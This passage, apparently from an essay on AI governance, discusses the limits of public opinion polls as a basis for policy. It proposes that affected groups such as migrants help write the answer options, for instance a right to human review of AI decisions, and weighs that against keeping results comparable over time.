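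The criticism is strongest when a government treats a survey as permission to act, and weaker when researchers use one to check a claim. Pollsters could address part of it by having people whom a release would affect help write the answer options, then asking a large random sample to choose among them. Migrants, for example, might add a right to have a person review an AI decision, which a pollster concerned with cyberattacks could easily leave out. This would take longer than an ordinary poll, and if a question's options changed every round, its results could not be compared over time. Pollsters could keep a few questions fixed and let participants revise the rest.
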